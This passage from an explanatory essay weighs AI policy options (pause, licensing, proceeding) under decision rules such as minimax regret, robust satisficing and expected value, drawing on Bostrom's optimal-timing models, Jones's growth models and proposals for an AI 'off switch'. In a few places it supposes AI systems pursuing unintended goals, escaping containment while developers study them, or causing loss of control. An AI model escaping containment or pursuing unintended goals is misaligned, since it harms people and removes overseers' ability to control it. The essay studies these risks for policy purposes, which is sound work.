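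A government could try to get round this with a lottery that had a 7.4 percent chance of selecting Proceed. The largest average regret, calculated before the draw, would again be 74. But if the lottery selected Proceed, everyone would face the full danger, and few people would accept that risk to reduce the largest average regret from 80 to 74. Splitting makes more sense for harms that stay local. For example, neighbouring states could adopt different rules for AI tutors and compare the results, because a bad tutor mostly harms its own pupils.

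### Grace's claim about unequal stakes

People often use regret reasoning about AI without naming the rule. Katja Grace, a co-founder of AI Impacts, argued in *Live disagreements with people around me* (November 2026) that stopping dangerous AI soon is far more important than avoiding too much regulation. She called it an obvious fact that the stakes of over-regulating are "minuscule" compared with those of under-regulating. In the notation above, the claim is that *L* is far greater than *G*.

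Grace supports this by arguing that badly designed rules would often just slow AI down, which is also a small loss, and that a halt is unlikely to last extremely long because people won't forget a technology that could do so much for them. Grace compares the fear of such a long halt to a person on fire refusing help with the flames in case they can never get warm again.

If Grace is right about the stakes, the argument doesn't need minimax regret. Suppose that a disaster would be 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary halt, and that a halt would prevent it. Expected value then also favours a halt if the chance of disaster is above about 0.1 percent. Even the sceptical forecasters gave a higher figure, 0.12 percent, for an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100. If a disaster would be only 20 times as bad, the threshold rises to 4.8 percent, and many forecasters put the chance lower than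 that.

The best reply is that over-regulation might do permanent damage. Dean Ball, who co-wrote the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the wrong rules, adopted too early, could lock society into a brittle political and economic order. Enforcing a worldwide halt might require an authority that controlled most of the world's advanced chips, and the people who ran it might not give up that power. The harm from an unnecessary halt would then be much greater than a few years' delay.

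The newsletter Stratechery took a stronger position in September 2026, in a passage quoted by Reece (2026). It said the idea of a national or global regime over AI was so off-putting that taking the risk seemed better, since "living freely counts for an awful lot as well". Many people have risked their own lives for freedom, but this choice would also risk the lives of everyone who disagreed with it.

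Others dispute Grace's supporting points. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, a post sponsored by the AI company Mechanize, the blogger Decker (2026) argues that nobody will ever know for certain that AI is safe, so a pause would be permanent. That follows only if a government demands certainty before lifting the pause. Decker points out that people communicate even though they can't prove they understand each other. By the same reasoning, a government could lift a pause once the evidence of safety was good enough.

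The engineer who blogs as prof serious (2026) argues in *Regulating What We Do Not Understand* that rules based on speculative harms protect established companies and obstruct the experiments needed to understand the risks. *Ways I Expect AI Regulation To Increase Extinction Risk* describes how strict rules could weaken the country that adopts them while others keep building AI. If rules can make a catastrophe more likely, the regret from over-regulating could be as large as the regret from doing too little.

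Ball's objection matters much less under minimax regret than under expected value. Suppose a pause always led to a bad permanent regime if AI turned out to be safe, so that Pause yielded −500 in Easy instead of 20. Its largest regret would rise to 600, but Pause would remain the minimax-regret choice because License's largest regret is 1,000. Under expected value, with probabilities of 60, 35 and 5 percent, Pause would fall from 19, a tie with License, to −293. A government that thinks AI is probably safe would therefore have good reason to take Ball's warning seriously.

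The warning is strongest against an indefinite worldwide halt with strict control of chips, and weaker against a two-year pause that ends unless legislators vote to renew it. An expiry date reduces the harm of an unnecessary pause, but it would also end the protection if the danger were real and legislators couldn't agree to renew the pause.

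## Policies that hold up across many scenarios and keep options open

A pause that expires unless legislators renew it is a provisional decision. Planners who deal with droughts, floods and wars have a method for making such decisions. They look for a policy that works acceptably in most of the futures they can imagine, and decide in advance how they would change it.

The more common approach is to predict the most likely threat and prepare for it, which can fail badly. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, give the example of the UK, which ranked an influenza pandemic as its top national risk from 2008 to 2020. Its preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading the disease, which happened with COVID-19.

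### Robust decision making, step by step

Robust decision making starts from a proposed policy and asks what would make it fail. Researchers at RAND, an American policy research organisation, developed it around 2000. Lempert, Popper and colleagues (2013), in *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions*, describe four steps:

1. The people involved in a decision set out their goals, the policies they might adopt and the facts they are unsure about.
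2. Analysts run each policy through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, changing the assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the combinations of assumptions under which a policy fails.
4. They compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses. The decision-makers then either choose one or revise it and start again.

A water agency in southern California used the method to check a 25-year plan that ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases, and it missed its cost goal in about 120 of them. Nearly all the failures came from three conditions occurring together: less rain, less of that rain reaching the aquifers, and a large effect of climate change on imported water. Failures fell to about 30 if the agency kept the plan but checked every five years whether supply was falling behind demand, and acted if it was. Some early spending on recycling and storage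 cut them to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change supported the result, because they didn't have to agree on a forecast.

The method can also show which disagreements matter. In 2007, when Congress was debating whether to renew a federal guarantee for terrorism insurance, RAND varied 17 assumptions to see whether renewal would save taxpayers money. The answer depended largely on two of them, the likelihood of a very large attack and the amount a future Congress would pay uninsured property owners. Two government bodies had concluded that renewal would cost money, but they had assumed that Congress would pay those owners nothing, and almost any other assumption reversed their conclusion.

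In the common example, suppose a government starts with License, which fails in Very hard. It could keep licensing and also build the means to halt development quickly if a danger appears later. If this reserve power lowers the payoff by 5 points in every state, the revised policy yields 75 in Easy and 55 in Hard. In Very hard, it yields −5 if the government halts development in time and −1005 if it doesn't.

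A real analysis of AI policy would need a model connecting rules to consequences, which is much harder to build for AI than for water. Hydrologists know roughly how rain fills an aquifer, but nobody knows nearly as well how licensing affects the chance of losing control of an AI system. Lempert and colleagues use the model only to work out what follows from each set of assumptions, so it doesn't have to predict accurately. But if the model leaves out a way licensing can fail, running it more times won't reveal the omission.

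### Robust satisficing and the level of the bar

Running the scenarios doesn't by itself select a policy. RAND's researchers tend to recommend robust satisficing, which favours the option that is acceptable in the most scenarios. In the common example, the choice depends on what counts as acceptable. The middle columns give the number of states in which each option passes:

| Lowest acceptable payoff | Proceed | License | Pause | Choice |
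|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | Pause |
| 10 | 1 | 2 | 2 | License and Pause tie |
| 50 | 1 | 2 | 0 | License |
| 70 | 1 | 1 | 0 | Proceed and License tie |
| 90 | 1 | 0 | 0 | Proceed |

Under this rule, a government that requires an outcome of at least 50 should license, and one that requires at least 0 should pause. If the bar is high enough, the rule selects Proceed. The rule therefore replaces an argument about probabilities with one about how good an outcome society should insist on. Voters may be better placed to judge that, but officials could pick the bar that gives the answer they already wanted.

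Counting passes also ignores how badly an option fails. With a bar of 50, Pause's payoff of 0 in Very hard counts as one failure, and so does License's payoff of −1000. Someone who cares mainly about preventing extinction should set the bar low enough that only a catastrophe falls below it. The rule then selects Pause, as maximin does.

In *Tough enough?*, the philosophers Mogensen and Thorstad (2022) use voting theory to defend robust satisficing. They object that rules such as Gilboa and Schmeidler's let one extreme probability assignment determine the choice, no matter how many others support a different option. They suggest treating each probability assignment the evidence allows as a voter.

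Suppose the chance of Hard is 35 percent and the chance of Very hard is anywhere from 1 to 10 percent. If each voter backs only the option with the highest expected value, License gets the voters who put Very hard below 5 percent, who make up 44 percent of the range, and Pause wins with the other 56 percent. But if the government offers a two-year pause and a five-year pause, and Pause's voters split evenly between them, License wins even though most voters would prefer either pause to License.

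Approval voting, in which people vote for every option they find acceptable, avoids this. Robust satisficing works the same way. If voters accept any option with an expected value of at least 15, all of them approve of Pause and about half approve of License, and adding a second kind of pause doesn't change that. But the result depends heavily on the threshold. If it rises to 30, a third of the voters approve of License and none approve of Pause.

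The defence requires a fixed bar, one that doesn't depend on which other options are available. RAND's researchers usually judge an option by its regret instead, so it passes if it comes close enough to the best one available, and this brings back the problem with decoys. Suppose a regret of up to 60 is acceptable and the only options are License and Pause. Pause passes in all three states and License in two. Adding Proceed raises Pause's regret in Easy from 60 to 80, so Pause now passes in only two states and ties with License. Mogensen and Thorstad also argue that a fixed bar suits catastrophes better, because if runaway warming made the planet uninhabitable, people would call that a catastrophe even if nobody could have prevented it.

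Their main worry is that counting scenarios implicitly reintroduces probabilities by giving each scenario equal weight. Suppose a regret of up to 50 is acceptable. License then passes in Easy and Hard, and Pause passes in Hard and Very hard, so they tie. Splitting Easy into two states makes License win, while splitting Very hard makes Pause win. With a fixed bar, the common example happens to avoid this problem because no option passes in a state where a higher-scoring one fails. Real policies are unlikely to fit this pattern.

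Mogensen and Thorstad have a possible reply when the voters are probability assignments. If the evidence doesn't support any exact probability, no figure in the range is the correct one, so giving the figures weights doesn't mean saying how likely each is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how persuasive this is, and they accept that it doesn't help when the voters are states of the world, since exactly one of those is true.

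### What analysts have tried on AI so far

Analysts have rarely applied these methods to AI. *tactical and operational exploratory modeling for ai*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, proposes software that would test AI policies in tens of thousands of simulated futures, and its author knew of nobody doing this.

The closest attempt is a pilot by Mengesha and colleagues, published in August 2026. To find out what a government must be able to do in an AI crisis, they collected 28 scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. For each type of threat they varied three features, such as whether anyone intended the harm, to avoid a list of only familiar crises. An earlier American exercise had that fault, since 12 of its 15 planning scenarios involved terrorism.

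The team listed 65 government capabilities and rated 13 of them against the scenarios. They judged whether each would help, whether a government could improvise it in time, whether it had a substitute, and what side effects it would have. They then ranked the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule counted the scenarios in which a capability helped without doing much harm, and another counted only threats to human existence.

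Most of the rules produced nearly the same ranking, with mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries near the top. Mengesha and colleagues suggest that governments could therefore start preparing before they agree on how cautious to be. But four of the five rules used the same minimum standard of effectiveness, so some agreement was to be expected. The fifth counted only capabilities that could change the course of a crisis. Under that rule, mobilising institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 percent.

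The researchers treat these results as tentative because they did the rating themselves and nobody rated a capability more than twice. They also recognise that when every scenario counts equally, the choice of scenarios implicitly weights the results. The pilot ranked preparations for a crisis and did not compare a pause with licensing.

Governments now have better material for testing policies across scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the UK's Government Office for Science, describes five futures without estimating their likelihood. In the mildest, AI progress slows and security measures contain most harms. In the most extreme, AI outperforms experts at nearly all cognitive tasks, and systems that pursue unintended goals pose severe risks. British government departments used an earlier set of scenarios to test their policies.

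In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) sort policies by argument instead of simulation. They consider some investments worthwhile whether AI transforms the economy in 2030 or 2050: expertise inside government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, ways to track progress and forums for international coordination. They think strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if the change comes soon. A pause would presumably fall in the same category. But they also say many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time if the shortest forecasts are right. The investments meant to suit every scenario may therefore do little in the one that most worries supporters of a pause.

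### Preparing to act before deciding to act

Three recent proposals would build capacity first, though they differ greatly in what they would build. They resemble the irreversible-harm principle, which recommends paying to keep the ability to prevent a harm later.

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI propose that governments avoid overregulating AI now while building the ability to regulate it well later. They assume that AI as transformative as the Industrial Revolution could arrive within about ten years, that its benefits will probably outweigh its risks, and that it will eventually need some regulation. They also assume that nobody yet knows the best rules and that capable institutions take a long time to build.

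The proposed measures include reporting requirements for AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, secure ways to share information with allies, and legal definitions that agencies can update quickly. Governments would also learn to test models before release and publish voluntary standards for protecting model weights from theft. Bullock (2026) contrasts this approach with using the precautionary principle to restrict frontier models until their developers prove them safe.

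The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation, thinks that building superhuman AI with current methods would likely cause human extinction, and it wants a long global halt. If that isn't politically possible yet, it proposes starting with an "off switch". MIRI's *Summary* of its research on AI governance describes this as the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and to verify that nobody is running one. Treaties that impose a halt go further, because they also settle when to use the switch. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked for something closer to the switch alone.

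MIRI regards it as "uncontroversial" that people should have some way of stopping a technology that might cause a catastrophe. Many people would agree in principle, though perhaps not with the measures needed to enforce a halt. These could include monitoring and restricting advanced chips, limiting the publication of better algorithms and steering leading researchers into safer work. At least the monitoring would have to be in place before a halt began.

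The third proposal is to make society better at withstanding harm from AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue for reforming institutions. Kapoor and Narayanan can support this and still reject estimates of the chance of extinction, because better defences against cyberattacks, for example, are useful whatever that chance is.

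Mengesha, in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, makes a related argument about a "robustness gap". AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing harm, through tests before release and limits on use. They say little about how companies and governments would work together if prevention failed, which could happen even if it were 99 percent reliable. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which AI developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans for specified scenarios. Each plan would state what would trigger action, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. Organisations might also post a bond that they would lose if they failed to act.

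How much resilience helps depends on the catastrophe. If Very hard means an attack that kills many millions, better defences might reduce the loss from −1000 to −700. With Hard at 35 percent, Pause would then overtake License when the chance of Very hard reached about 7 percent, instead of 5. But no one can recover from extinction, and Mengesha accepts that prevention still matters most for existential risks. The pilot supports this, since existing institutions could handle part of a biological or cyber crisis, while some loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 rated capabilities at once.

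### Who pays, and who holds the switch

Supporters of all three proposals present them as sensible whatever one believes about AI. Winter and Bullock say that optimists and pessimists should agree on building the capacity even if they later disagree about using it. For that to be strictly true, licensing with a reserve power to halt would have to dominate licensing without it, but it yields 75 instead of 80 in Easy, where nobody ever needs the power.

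That loss is like an insurance premium, and paying it can still make sense. Write *q* for the chance of Very hard and *d* for the chance that the government would halt development in time. The reserve power prevents a loss of 1,000 with probability *q* × *d* and costs 5, so under expected value it is worth having if

*q* × *d* > 0.5 percent.

Someone who puts *q* at 5 percent should want the measure if *d* is above 10 percent, but someone who puts *q* at 0.4 percent should reject it even if it were certain to work. The claim that everyone should agree is therefore most plausible for measures that require very little sacrifice or have other uses, such as better security against theft.

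Winter and Bullock say that their measures would place only "negligible burdens" on AI companies and that taxpayers would bear the cost. That is believable for whistleblower protection and hiring experts, but less certain for testing, which could become mandatory under their proposal. Poorly designed rules can protect established companies and discourage research, and Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody can count the innovations that never happen as a result. Mengesha expects the opposite political problem, in which organisations have reason to prepare too little because they would bear the costs of slowing down or keeping resources on standby, while everyone would share the benefits.

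Winter and Bullock also argue that, with so much at stake, almost anything a government can do to improve the odds even slightly is worth doing. But the same argument would justify a pause, which they want to avoid for now, if a pause improved the odds even slightly. Sarma and colleagues note more generally that people can defend almost any amount of precautionary spending by appealing to catastrophic risk.

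Whoever controls an off switch could also use it for other purposes, a risk that reporting rules mostly don't carry. A government might shut down a political opponent's company, or a group of powerful states might keep advanced AI for themselves. MIRI acknowledges that controlling AI safely requires giving fewer parties power over it. It considers the danger of permanent authoritarian rule relatively low if countries build the switch together, and more severe if one country has already gained a decisive lead.

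A small chance of abuse could outweigh the benefit of the reserve power. With *q* at 5 percent and *d* at 20 percent, the power adds 10 points and takes away 5, for a net gain of 5. If abuse would cause a loss of 500 points, a 1 percent chance of it cancels that gain. With *q* at 30 percent and *d* at 50 percent, the chance of abuse would have to reach 29 percent to cancel the gain. So people who think AI is probably safe have good reason to worry about who controls the reserve power, while people who expect disaster have reason to accept it even if it is badly governed.

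Political control can weaken the capacity as well as corrupt it. A reader of AI Frontiers, the newsletter that published Bullock's summary, objected that the president can now fire US regulators at will, which makes it hard for an agency to build up expert staff. Another reader liked the proposal because it separates building the capacity from deciding when to use it, but that separation is weaker if the same president controls both.

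### Waiting for a warning

A government that builds capacity and postpones restrictions is relying on danger becoming visible in time to act. Winter and Bullock would regulate more strongly once the need is clear. MIRI replies that there is no guarantee of a warning before a catastrophe, so countries might have to halt development without waiting for a warning.

In the common example, if the chance of Hard is 35 percent and that of Very hard is 10 percent, licensing with the reserve power beats an immediate pause only if *d* is above 58 percent. Here *d* is the chance that a clear sign appears early enough and the government acts on it. If the sign has a 75 percent chance of appearing in time, and the government has a 75 percent chance of acting on it once it appears, *d* is about 56 percent and pausing now is slightly better.

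There are reasons to doubt both steps. According to the LessWrong proposal, when everyone keeps information secret, a warning sign may appear only when a government needs to respond. Sarma and colleagues observe that AI systems have passed professional exams and reached top scores on tests meant to last for years, but no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation in which people contributed much less to preventing a disaster when they didn't know where the danger point was, even though they preferred to cooperate. Officials could face the same difficulty if they disagreed about whether an AI system had crossed a dangerous threshold.

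Agreeing on the response in advance would help, but Mengesha and colleagues deliberately left the question of when to invest in a capability out of their pilot. Sarma and colleagues want clear triggers for reassessing policy, yet they advise against automatic responses, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. That flexibility is reasonable for most policies, but with a halt, officials would have to make the hardest decision under pressure, while companies and investors argued that the danger wasn't yet proven.

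Winter and Bullock argue for starting now on the assumption that institutions take a long time to build. The same assumption can also support slowing development. If the institutions need five years and dangerous systems could arrive in three, starting now isn't enough, and the government would have to slow development to have the option at all.

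## What a pause would give up

Slowing development also delays the benefits of more capable AI. In the common example, that loss is at most 80 points, and Pause never scores below 0, which represents life much as it is today. But about 170,000 people die every day, most of them from age-related and other medical causes, and nearly everyone now alive will die within decades unless medicine improves enormously. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, today's world is not the safe minimum that a score of 0 implies.

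The philosopher Nick Bostrom sets out this objection in detail in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many people to worry about AI catastrophe, but he now argues that even a high chance of catastrophe can be worth accepting. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) to operating on a patient with severe heart disease, while some critics compare it to Russian roulette. Without the operation, the patient has a small chance of dying each day, and those chances add up. The operation carries a much higher chance of immediate death but could give the patient many healthy years.

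The comparison is awkward for maximin. If a patient following that rule were sure of a few more months without surgery, they would refuse any operation that could be fatal, however good the odds.

### Launching now or never

Bostrom starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. He assumes that a successful launch would keep everyone's chance of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

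(1 − *x*) × 1400 > 40, or *x* < 97 percent.

The limit would be much lower, at 33 percent, if people could expect to live 60 years after a successful launch instead of 1,400.

For the general formula, write *m*₀ for the yearly chance of dying without superintelligence and *m*₁ for the chance after a success. Write *q*₀ and *q*₁ for the quality of life before and after. Launching raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

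*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀).

When the yearly chance of dying is constant, life expectancy in years is 1 divided by that chance, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5 percent a year and 1,400 years to about 0.07 percent. If life after a success were also twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6 and 66.7 percent.

Nearly every published estimate of extinction risk is below 97 percent, including those of many people who want a pause. On these assumptions, those people should prefer launching now to never launching. But few of them want AI development to stop forever, so the more useful question is how long to wait. Bostrom notes that even Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superintelligence to kill everyone and propose a global ban with no end date, seem to favour building it eventually.

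### The best delay

Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by a fixed fraction *g* each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. If the risk today is *p*, the delay that gives people now alive the highest life expectancy is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)], where *r* = −ln(1 − *g*).

If the quantity in square brackets is 1 or less, waiting doesn't help. For a risk of 20 percent that falls by a tenth each year, *r* is 0.105 and the quantity in brackets is 1.07, so the best delay is about eight months. Bostrom gives these results for other cases:

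| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Long delays make sense only when the risk is high and safety research progresses at a moderate pace. If research makes little progress, people gain almost nothing by waiting for it, and if it is very fast, most of the work is soon done. At a risk of 50 percent, the best delay rises from zero to nine years and then falls to less than two as safety research becomes more productive. Gan therefore had good reason to treat that productivity as the central unknown.

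These figures value a year of life centuries from now as much as next year. Many people care less about the distant future, and discounting later years by 3 percent a year makes a large difference, because most of the gain is so far away. Adding 0.03 to both chances of dying in the general formula lowers the now-or-never limit from 97 percent to about 44 percent. Bostrom then makes life after a success twice as good, and finally lets extra years count for less to people who already have many. With the risk falling by 10 percent a year, the best delays change as follows:

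| Assumptions, each added to those above it | Risk today 20% | Risk today 50% | Risk today 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every year counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good after success | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing value of extra years | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

After the delays in the last row, the launch would still have an 18 to 21 percent chance of killing everyone.

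Giving priority to the worst-off generally shortens the delay, though Bostrom doesn't say by how much. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if a launch goes wrong and more to gain if it succeeds, and many of them would die waiting for better odds. One view of fairness supports a longer delay. On this view, 70 years make a full life and later years add little, so the young have the strongest claim to more years, and an early launch puts those years at risk. Bostrom rejects this view, partly on the grounds that people may undervalue later years only because old age is now so often miserable. Even so, in one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health.

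The model probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. It assumes a constant 2.5 percent chance of dying each year, which gives the right average remaining lifespan of 40 years, but 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.8 percent of the world's population a year. Most people now alive are young enough to survive a delay of several years. When the risk is 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, the model's best delay is eight months. With a death rate of 0.8 to 1 percent, which allows for people growing older, the best delay is nine to eleven years, longer than many of the pauses now under discussion.

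### Pausing at the last moment

Safety research may also go faster at some times than at others. Bostrom expects it to go fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it widely, because they can then study the system itself and use its abilities in their research.

In one of his scenarios, such a system is five years away. The risk falls by 5 percent a year until the system exists, then at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the following year, and more slowly after that. The best pause once the system exists is about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent. If developers could skip the five-year wait, the better approach in both cases, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", would be to build the system at once and then pause for 1.3 years.

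He also considers developers who don't know how dangerous the system is but can test it. In the same scenario, with initial risks from 1 to 99 percent treated as equally likely, the best plan without tests is to launch after 1.3 years. With tests, developers launch early if the system keeps passing and late if it keeps failing. Testing raises the average wait to 3.2 years and lowers the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 percent.

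This is close to the conditional pause that Alaga and Schuett proposed, and it has the same weakness. The calculation assumes that an AI catastrophe can happen only at launch. If the system could escape while developers were studying it, or if spies could steal a copy, racing to build it would make a catastrophe possible sooner. This is a serious worry because, as Barnett points out, a finished model needs only a few chips to run. A late pause adds more safety per month only if developers can keep the system contained throughout.

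### Who counts, and who would take the gamble

Bostrom's calculation covers only people who are alive now. Extinction would also prevent every later generation, and a small adjustment to his formula shows how much that matters. Suppose people value the survival of later generations as much as *F* extra years of their own lives, and that those generations would do equally well with or without superintelligence. Never launching is then worth 40 + *F* years, and launching is worth (1 − *x*) × (1400 + *F*), so the limit becomes

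*x* < 1360 / (1400 + *F*).

The limit falls from 97 to 49 percent if *F* is 1,400, and to 10 percent if *F* is 12,200. In 2003 Bostrom himself argued that, for someone who counts all possible future people, even very long delays can be worthwhile if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for leaving these people out. Bostrom says he adopts this perspective only to see where it leads and leaves the wider one for future work. Häggström calls this "a kind of deniability clause", because it lets Bostrom publish an argument for speed and then disown the recommendation. He also fears that politicians and AI executives will take the results literally.

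In a discussion below the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom replied that he wouldn't defend the paper's perspective as correct. It considers only "existing people," a restriction he put in the subtitle. He thinks it is worth studying separately because it could be one part of a more complicated view. That is a normal way to do philosophy, but "swift to harbor, slow to berth" is practical advice, and it loses much of its support if future generations count for a lot.

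Many of the people who do count in the model would also refuse its gambles. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them immediately, but he adjusts for this only mildly. Leaving aside discounting and quality of life, someone who expects to live 40 more years and has the risk attitude assumed in his main results would accept a coin flip between immediate death and about 102 more years. People with dependants or plans for the next few years might want much better odds.

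Häggström imagines asking an ordinary person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000. He expects nobody to answer 95 percent, or 20, or even 1. He thinks developers should need the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and he faults Bostrom for not discussing consent. Bostrom replies in the online discussion that someone can study a patient's options without claiming the right to choose for the patient. That answers the charge of elitism but leaves open whether developers may go ahead if most people refuse.

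An average also doesn't always show how deaths are distributed. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk in his formula to mean the expected share of humanity that dies. Then killing 97 percent of people for certain so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years would leave average remaining life expectancy about the same. He doesn't propose this trade, and he has reasons for treating deliberate killing differently from a risky technology. But anyone who finds the trade monstrous already believes that life expectancy isn't the only thing that matters.

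The last major assumption is that success brings very long lives. If there is only a 10 percent chance that superintelligence leads to 1,400 years, and people otherwise get 60, the average after success is 194 years and the limit is still 79 percent. So calling 1,400 years unlikely is not enough to dismiss the result. But most of that average now comes from a 10 percent chance, and many people refuse that kind of gamble.

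Medicine might also improve without superintelligence, partly with the help of existing AI systems. Bostrom accepts that this would justify a longer wait. If people became confident that age-related decline would fall by 90 percent within five years, they could sensibly wait 50 years for a safe launch, because most would expect to live to see it.

He also says that his analysis doesn't support any particular policy by itself, since nobody can just choose a launch date. Pausing too early might make people unwilling to pause again when it mattered. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause, AI could advance suddenly when it ended. He is least worried about a leading company that uses up its lead on extra precautions, because that kind of pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up.

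### How much extinction risk economic growth could justify

A pause could also give up faster economic growth. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asks how much extinction risk a society should accept to become richer. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of ending humanity in each year of use. Under these assumptions, people should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, where ten is the growth rate divided by the yearly risk. In the United States, a year of life is worth about six times a year's consumption today, and that ratio rises as people get richer.

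How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure as relative risk aversion. If relative risk aversion is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If it is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57 percent richer and have taken a 4 percent risk. If the yearly risk of extinction is 2 percent instead of 1 percent, they shouldn't use the AI at all in either case.

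His second model has a single risk at the start. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and people live for 100 years on average. This table gives the highest risk of extinction worth accepting:

| What successful AI brings | Risk aversion about 1 | Risk aversion 2 | Risk aversion 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10% growth and lives twice as long | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
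| Unlimited consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Unlimited consumption and lives twice as long | 95% | 30% | 27% |

With risk aversion of 2 or more, even unlimited consumption justifies only a small risk, because people who are already rich gain little from consuming more. Extra years of life don't lose their value in this way. In both Jones's model and Bostrom's, the case for accepting a large risk therefore rests mainly on longer lives.

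Jones also counts future generations, which doesn't always lower the acceptable risk. Suppose AI brings unlimited consumption and risk aversion is 2. Giving more weight to the future then lowers the acceptable risk from 7 to 3 percent if lifespans stay the same, but raises it from 30 to 91 percent if AI doubles lifespans, because every later generation would also live longer. This is a strong argument against a permanent ban but a much weaker one against a pause, since people born a century from now would still get the longer lives if the present generation waited 20 years.

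Jones doesn't offer the models as an answer to whether society should shut AI down. The models leave out the option of waiting for safety research. They also treat the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a 10 percent chance of extinction, although he recognises that many people consider extinction worse.

### Spending on safety instead of stopping

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, assumes that companies will develop AI anyway and asks how much society should pay to make it safer. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they assess safety rules. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3 percent.

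The right amount also depends on how much the spending would reduce the risk, which nobody knows. Jones therefore ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including extinction risks from 0 to 2 percent. Spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year was worthwhile in 65 percent of them, and the average best amount was 8.1 percent of GDP. In a third of the simulations the best amount was zero, because the risk was very low or the spending reduced it too little. Jones gave future generations no weight in any of these figures.

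By the same valuation, a pause that cut everyone's chance of dying by half a percentage point would be worth about $50,000 per person, or more than half of annual GDP. But if the pause also delayed treatments that would have saved just as many lives, the net benefit would be zero.

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, the philosophers Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley reach a similar conclusion about public spending on several dangers at once. They propose measures against nuclear war, pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years. They think these measures would cut at least 0.1 percentage points from the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people. At a low value of $7 million per life and a high discount rate of 7 percent, the American lives saved would be worth at least $646 billion. About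 $517 billion of that benefit would go to Americans already alive.

Research on AI safety and governance accounts for at most about $10 billion of the budget, so the calculation reveals little about the returns on AI safety alone. It does show that a government can justify substantial precautions without relying on maximin or on the interests of future generations. But the authors warn that very cautious regulation could deprive people of cures and other technologies that would improve and extend their lives. They also think that measures such as paying researchers to stay away from slightly risky technologies would burden the present generation too heavily, and that voters would reject a government that imposed such burdens.

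### What large benefits do to each rule

The common example can represent much larger benefits. Suppose Proceed yields 2,000 in Easy, and License yields 1,900 in Easy and 1,800 in Hard. The payoffs of Pause and the value of a catastrophe stay the same.

| | Easy | Hard | Very hard | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 2000 | −1000 | −1000 | 2800 |
| License | 1900 | 1800 | −1000 | 1000 |
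| Pause | 20 | 20 | 0 | 1980 |

Maximin still selects Pause, because the worst payoffs haven't changed. Minimax regret now selects License, because pausing when AI is easy to make safe would give up 1,980 points, almost twice what License loses in the Very hard case.

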